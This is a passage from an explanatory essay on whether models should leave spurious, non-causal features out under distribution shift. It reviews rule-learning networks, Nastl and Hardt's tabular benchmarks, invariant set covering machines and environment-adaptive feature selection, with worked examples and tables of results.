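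Phua's generator could produce similar tasks. It would give the network examples in which a distractor matches the label 90% of the time, then use the hidden rule to label new examples in which the distractor is set by a coin flip. A rule based on that distractor would score 90% on the given examples and 50% on the new ones, and the loss on the new examples would push the network away from it. Since the generator creates the distractors, nobody would have to annotate them by hand.

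This would not work for every spurious feature. If the hidden rule is "fever" and 10% of the labels are wrong, then fever matches the label 90% of the time, as often as the distractor does. The pooled examples can't separate the two, so the network could only learn which kind of feature was more common in its training tasks. If relying on strong but imperfect literals was always penalized in training, the network might reject true symptoms in a hospital with careless record-keeping.

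The tasks would also have to vary. Harutyunyan and colleagues used only one type of synthetic spurious feature in their multi-task training, and the resulting network failed almost completely on Waterbirds-severe. They conclude that a general learner probably needs diverse tasks with diverse spurious features. For rule learners, the tasks could include distractors of different strengths, distractors that are wrong on the same examples, and distractors that predict the label only when a certain symptom is present.

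### A reply on Phua's behalf

Phua could argue that the injected features imitate data pooled from hospitals with opposite practices, where the network should leave the feature out. This holds when the opposite relations cancel, but an ordinary greedy learner would also leave the feature out then, because it has no information gain. The relations don't cancel if hospital A, where the stamp is right 90% of the time, supplies 80% of the records and hospital B, where it is right 30% of the time, supplies the rest. The stamp is then right 78% of the time overall, and the injected features don't train the network for such cases.

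A better reply is that the rest of the training could have taught the network to resist distractors, even though the injected features taught it nothing about them. Without label noise, the hidden rule fits every example, whereas a distractor of strength 0.9 is wrong about one time in ten. Over about four million episodes, the network may have learned to look for combinations of literals that fit exactly and to pass over a strong literal that has exceptions. The published results don't rule this out, and the high scores with weak distractors are consistent with it.

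This defence is probably weaker for longer rules. Without distractors, the network usually recovers short rules, including 91.5% of those with one clause of two literals, but it misses about three quarters of the longest ones tested. When it can't find the whole rule, there is no exact fit for it to learn, and a distractor that is right 90% of the time may be the best literal available. Phua could check this by reporting the reversed-distractor scores separately for each rule length.

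## Whether leaving spurious features out pays on real data

Most of the tests described so far deliberately reverse a spurious relation. Between real regions, schools or hospitals, the relation may weaken only slightly, in which case a model that ignores the spurious feature loses useful information. The largest comparison on real tabular data showed no benefit from restricting models to causal features.

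### Causal features against all features

Nastl and Hardt (*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, 2024) studied 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they trained models in one or more domains, such as regions or groups of patients, and tested them in another. Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a 2023 benchmark of tabular data by Gardner and colleagues. Earlier work on that benchmark had found that methods designed for distribution shifts did not consistently beat ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found the same for images in 2020.

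Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research and, for the intensive-care data, the advice of a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects the feature. A wider set, "arguably causal", adds features that plausibly affect the label or that both affect it and respond to it. For income, the causal features are age, sex, race and place of birth. Education and occupation are only arguably causal, because income also affects what people can study and which jobs they take.

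| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | New England |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | People without a high school diploma |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | The South |
| Hypertension | 18 | 14 | 5 | Overweight or obese people |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | Patients insured by Medicare |

On each set of features, they trained tree ensembles, neural networks and methods built to handle shifts between domains, tuning the settings only on data from the training domains. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy both inside and outside the training domains, allowing for error bars. The arguably causal set came second and the causal set last. The advantage varied a lot. For diabetes, the plotted results outside the training domains span about one percentage point, while for income they span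 well over ten.

Accuracy with causal features was lower, and it was also no more stable across domains. In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less from the training domains to the test domain with all features than with causal features. The causal set had the smaller drop only for hospital mortality, where its models predicted the more common outcome.

Five tasks had features that the label almost certainly influences, such as weeks worked in the past year when the label is unemployment. Adding these features to the causal ones also improved accuracy outside the training domains in all five tasks, even though models that used them alone did extremely badly there in two.

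Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of the features for most tasks. None clearly beat the full set, except in ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a pupil answers an online question correctly. All the subsets that did better there lacked the feature recording which skill the question tests. That feature, the only one worth removing, is almost certainly a cause of whether the pupil answers correctly, but the mix of skills differs greatly between schools.

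IRM and four related algorithms that search for invariance never outperformed ordinary models trained on the hand-picked, arguably causal features. ICP, another such algorithm, selected any features as causes in only one of the six tasks where it could run.

### What the causal sets leave out

Four demographic facts are not much information for predicting a person's income. In seven of the 16 tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the majority label, so their failure is weak evidence about what a complete set of causes could do. The arguably causal sets are a fairer test. They also failed to beat the full sets, although accuracy dropped by about the same amount with both in 15 tasks.

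Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, explain how a missing cause can make a non-causal feature valuable. In their example,

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise

X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

where C₁ is missing from the table and X has no effect on Y. All the causes and noise terms are independent with variance 1. A model that uses C₂ alone has an expected squared error of 2. Adding X lowers it to 1.5, because X carries information about C₁.

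Including X also makes the model more robust to some shifts. If the average of C₁ rises by δ in a new environment, the error of the C₂ model grows by δ², but the error of the model with X grows by only δ²/4. For a model trained without such disturbances, the noise variance in X would have to rise from 1 to more than 3 before dropping X reduced the error.

The features that helped in Nastl and Hardt's tasks look like such stand-ins. When Nastl and Hardt removed non-causal features one at a time, income predictions outside the training regions got worse without marital status, employer health insurance or the survey year. None of these clearly causes a person's income, but each carries information about economic circumstances that the table doesn't record directly.

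They also suggest a more general explanation, that if all the domains are positive reweightings of one another, the best classifier in one is the best in every other. This holds if the weights depend only on the features, because the distribution of the label given all the features then stays the same, but it fails if the weights also depend on the label. The Colored MNIST environments contain the same combinations of digit, colour and label in different proportions, so they are reweightings of one another, yet the best classifier follows colour in training and does the opposite at test.

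Feature selection has drawbacks even when the data distribution doesn't shift. Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, generated 3,450 synthetic tables and gave each learner the smallest set of features that makes all the others redundant. This set contains the label's causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. Using it reduced the median error by 35% for ridge regression, a linear method that keeps every feature, but by only 4% for the boosted trees of XGBoost. Trees already select features when they choose their splits, so they gain less from selection beforehand.

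Leaving out an informative feature also tends to do more harm than keeping a redundant one. In a linear model with noise variance σ² and n examples, each redundant feature adds about σ²/n to the expected squared error. Twenty redundant features and 1,000 examples add 0.02σ², and more data shrinks this further. Omitting an informative feature adds error that more data can't remove. Wan and colleagues found that omissions did more harm than additions for every learner they tested. A rule learner that excludes every doubtful feature is therefore making the more harmful kind of mistake, unless the feature's relation to the label is going to change.

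### Rule learners on real tables

Godon and colleagues tested their invariant set covering machine on six of the datasets that Nastl and Hardt used. They treated the training and test domains as two environments and allowed up to ten conditions per rule. The new algorithm chose more causal features than the ordinary set covering machine on four datasets and about as many on a fifth. Its error was higher on five:

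| Dataset | Ordinary set covering machine | Invariant version |
|---|---|---|
| Food stamps | 19% | 19% |
| Income | 27% | 32% |
| ASSISTments | 7% | 11% |
| College completion | 8% | 11% |
| Hospital readmission | 38% | 46% |
| Health care use | 27% | 34% |

Godon and colleagues split each dataset into random halves, so these errors show how much the restriction reduces accuracy when conditions stay the same, but not how much it helps when they change. Phua's real-data comparison for the Neural Rule Inducer has the same limitation, because it tested each rule on other records from the same dataset. A better test would compare several regions during training and score the rule in a region the learner has never seen. Eight of Nastl and Hardt's tasks have enough training domains for this.

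The size of the datasets may explain part of the extra error. The income data cover 1.66 million people. In a leaf with 20,000 people from the smaller environment and many more from the larger one, the algorithm's test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one percentage point. Missing causes can easily produce a difference that small, and the algorithm would then discard a useful condition. Replacing the significance test with a threshold on the size of the difference might avoid this.

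The count of causal features also needs care because it relies on Nastl and Hardt's classification, which they made under uncertainty and advise others to reuse with caution. Splitting categories into separate columns also inflates the count. The 23 income features became 232 columns, 66 of them causal. In the food stamp data, 57% of the columns count as causal, so a random choice of ten would include five or six on average. The invariant algorithm picked more causal features than random choice would on four datasets, and the ordinary algorithm did so on two.

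Du and colleagues instead define the robustness of a rule ensemble as its loss in the worst environment, so a small drop in average accuracy would not make it less robust by their definition. But the gains described earlier come from generated data and coloured digits, where the experimenter made the spurious relation unstable.

The most favourable real-data result for tree learners comes from DeLise, who applied era splitting to stock market data from Numerai, a hedge fund that partly funded the research. Each row describes one stock at one date, the label is a score for its expected return, and the eras are periods of time. He reports that the new splitting criteria outperformed standard boosted trees on these data. Across all four of his experiments, they also narrowed the gap between training and test performance, with directional era splitting doing best.

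Era splitting is promising for markets because economic conditions keep changing and real signals are weak relative to the noise, so many patterns hold in one period and vanish in the next. It can also keep signals that vary in strength, which an exact test would discard.

### Weak shifts, reversals and the worst case

Defenders of causal prediction reply that these benchmarks contain the wrong shifts. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined Nastl and Hardt's plots of how each feature's relation to the label changed between domains, for three of the tasks where the causal features had lost by the widest margins. Many non-causal features barely shifted, and some of the largest shifts were in features classified as causal, such as race and place of birth in the income data. They conclude that either the features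 were misclassified or unmeasured variables interfere. Either way, the set of causal features tested lacked the stability that such features should have in theory.

That is a fair defence of the theory, but it only weakly supports leaving spurious features out in practice, because someone choosing features for a new table has the same incomplete records and uncertain knowledge of causes as Nastl and Hardt had.

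Machlanski and colleagues also built an example in which the causal model wins:

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r is a group of features labeled non-causal, and s is 1 in training. The equation uses r to produce y, however, so r is strictly a cause whose effect changes. The model with all the features was more accurate when s stayed at 1, but the model with only x was more accurate when s became −1.

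The same equation shows how large a change has to be. Let B be the variance that b·r contributes in training, and assume that x and r are independent and r has mean zero. The table gives each model's expected squared error beyond the unavoidable noise.

| Relation in the new environment | All features | Causal feature only |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (s = 1) | 0 | B |
| Half as strong (s = 0.5) | 0.25B | 0.25B |
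| Gone (s = 0) | B | 0 |
| Reversed (s = −1) | 4B | B |

Keeping the unstable features reduces error when more than half of the relation survives. If each new environment either preserves or reverses the relation, keeping them gives a lower average error when reversals happen less than a quarter of the time. But for a user who cares about the worst environment, dropping them is better if even one reversal is possible, because the worst error is 4B with them and B without them.

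In Colored MNIST, the colour rule's accuracy falls from 85% to 10% when the correlation between colour and label reverses, while the digit rule's accuracy stays at 75%. The colour rule is therefore more accurate on average unless more than about 13% of new environments resemble the reversed one. A hospital may still reasonably reject a rule like this, even if it is more accurate on average, because it would give the wrong answer for nearly all patients at a hospital where the correlation is reversed.

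Some evidence on worst cases favours causal methods. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that a causally motivated method was only competitive with others on average accuracy over real datasets but had the best accuracy in the worst domain. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) finds, in an invented lung cancer example, that a non-causal model has lower error than a causal one on data like its training set but higher error when the relations among the features change.

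*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) uses data from real interventions on genes to predict the activity of one gene from that of others. In some cases, the experimenters had disturbed a gene that was strongly correlated with the target but did not cause its activity. A model using an invariant subset of genes made less severe mistakes in those cases than one fitted to the pooled data. When the experimenters disturbed a cause instead, the input genes remained good predictors. However, the researchers picked the non-causal cases to be difficult, and a baseline that used none of the genes also did comparatively well on them.

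Nastl and Hardt themselves name two medical problems where causal methods might help. One is the pneumonia project, where the asthma pattern would break down if hospitals sent asthmatics home. The other concerns a hospital database whose record-keeping software changed in 2008. Models trained on raw measurements from 2001 and 2002 got much worse after the change, but models stayed surprisingly accurate when experts had first grouped different measurements of the same quantity. Grouping kept the unstable columns but turned them into features that kept their meaning under the new software.

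These cases suggest that keeping non-causal features is better when the shift changes a hidden cause they stand in for, or leaves most of their relation to the label intact. They also suggest dropping a non-causal feature when a new ward policy, a new recording system or a direct intervention affects it strongly enough. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features did better only when the shift was strong and affected nothing but the label's effects. Leaving out a spurious feature doesn't reduce accuracy if the measured causes determine the label and the learner can express the true rule, as with the four flu symptoms.

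Godon and colleagues have in mind biologists who read a rule mainly to find genetic traits that a drug might target, rather than to make predictions. An effect of the disease could predict it very well and still be useless as a target. For these biologists, a rule with an error of 32% and the right features may be more useful than one with 27% and the wrong ones, but only if the features really are causes, which accuracy on real data can't confirm.

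### Choosing features for each environment

Zuo and Wang propose keeping spurious features and learning when to trust them. Their method needs labelled data from several environments for training, but only unlabelled records from the new one:

1. Fit one model for each candidate set of features, using the pooled training data.
2. Measure each model's error in every training environment.
3. Summarise the features in each environment without looking at the labels, for example by their averages, spreads and correlations.
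4. Train a selector that uses these summaries to choose the set with the lowest expected error.
5. In a new environment, compute the same summary and use the set that the selector picks.

The selector can be a decision tree, so a person can read when the method relies on a feature. The selector chose between linear models in these experiments, but the first version of the method also allows the models to be rules.

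The flu example shows why the summary matters. Both hospitals stamp half of all records, so the share of stamped records doesn't distinguish them. But fever is more common among flu patients at both hospitals, so stamps and fever are positively correlated at hospital A and negatively correlated at hospital B. A selector given this correlation could keep the stamp at A and drop it at B without access to anyone's diagnosis there, provided it had been trained on hospitals of both kinds.

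Zuo and Wang tested the method on hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., treating each of 730 days as an environment and choosing among four weather features. They also predicted the logarithm of income in US census data, with the 50 states and Puerto Rico as environments. The census data has 590 columns, too many to try every subset, so this test used a version of the method that gives each feature an adjustable weight. The table shows mean squared errors on environments held out of training.

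| Method | Bicycle rentals | Log income |
|---|---|---|
| All features, least squares | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| ICP | 47.44 | not run |
| Features chosen per environment | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| All coefficients adjusted per environment | 30.37 | 0.6134 |

Choosing features reduced the error by about 4% for bicycle rentals and 0.4% for income, and the income differences are small compared with the variation between groups of states. ICP found no invariant features for bicycle rentals, so it predicted the average instead. These gains are modest, and the more flexible method in the last row did better on both tasks.

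A flexible method can make very large errors in an unfamiliar environment, though. When Zuo and Wang replaced the learned summary of the income data with a fixed one, the flexible method's average error rose to 1.18, mainly because its error in Alaska was 24.11. The error there was 0.89 with selected features and 0.78 with all of them. The selector can only choose or average models that already worked on the pooled data, so it is less likely to make extreme errors.

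The selector can't learn to drop a feature that was reliable in every training environment. It also needs a batch of new records, since a single patient has no averages or correlations. Some shifts also look identical without labels. In the example with the hidden cause, extra variation in C₁ and extra noise in X change the observed features in exactly the same way, but the first makes X more useful and the second makes it less useful. No selector that uses only unlabelled records can therefore choose correctly in both cases.

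A few labelled records from the new environment can settle such cases. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* studies how to choose among M candidate linear regression models, each using a set of features that may be invariant. With enough data from the old environments and limits on how much the features shift, the number of new labelled records needed is roughly proportional to log(M)/Δ, where Δ is the gap in error between the best model and the next best. The paper proves that no method can reliably pick the better of two models with far fewer records. Large shifts tend to widen the gap, so choosing a model takes fewer labelled records when a wrong choice would do more harm.
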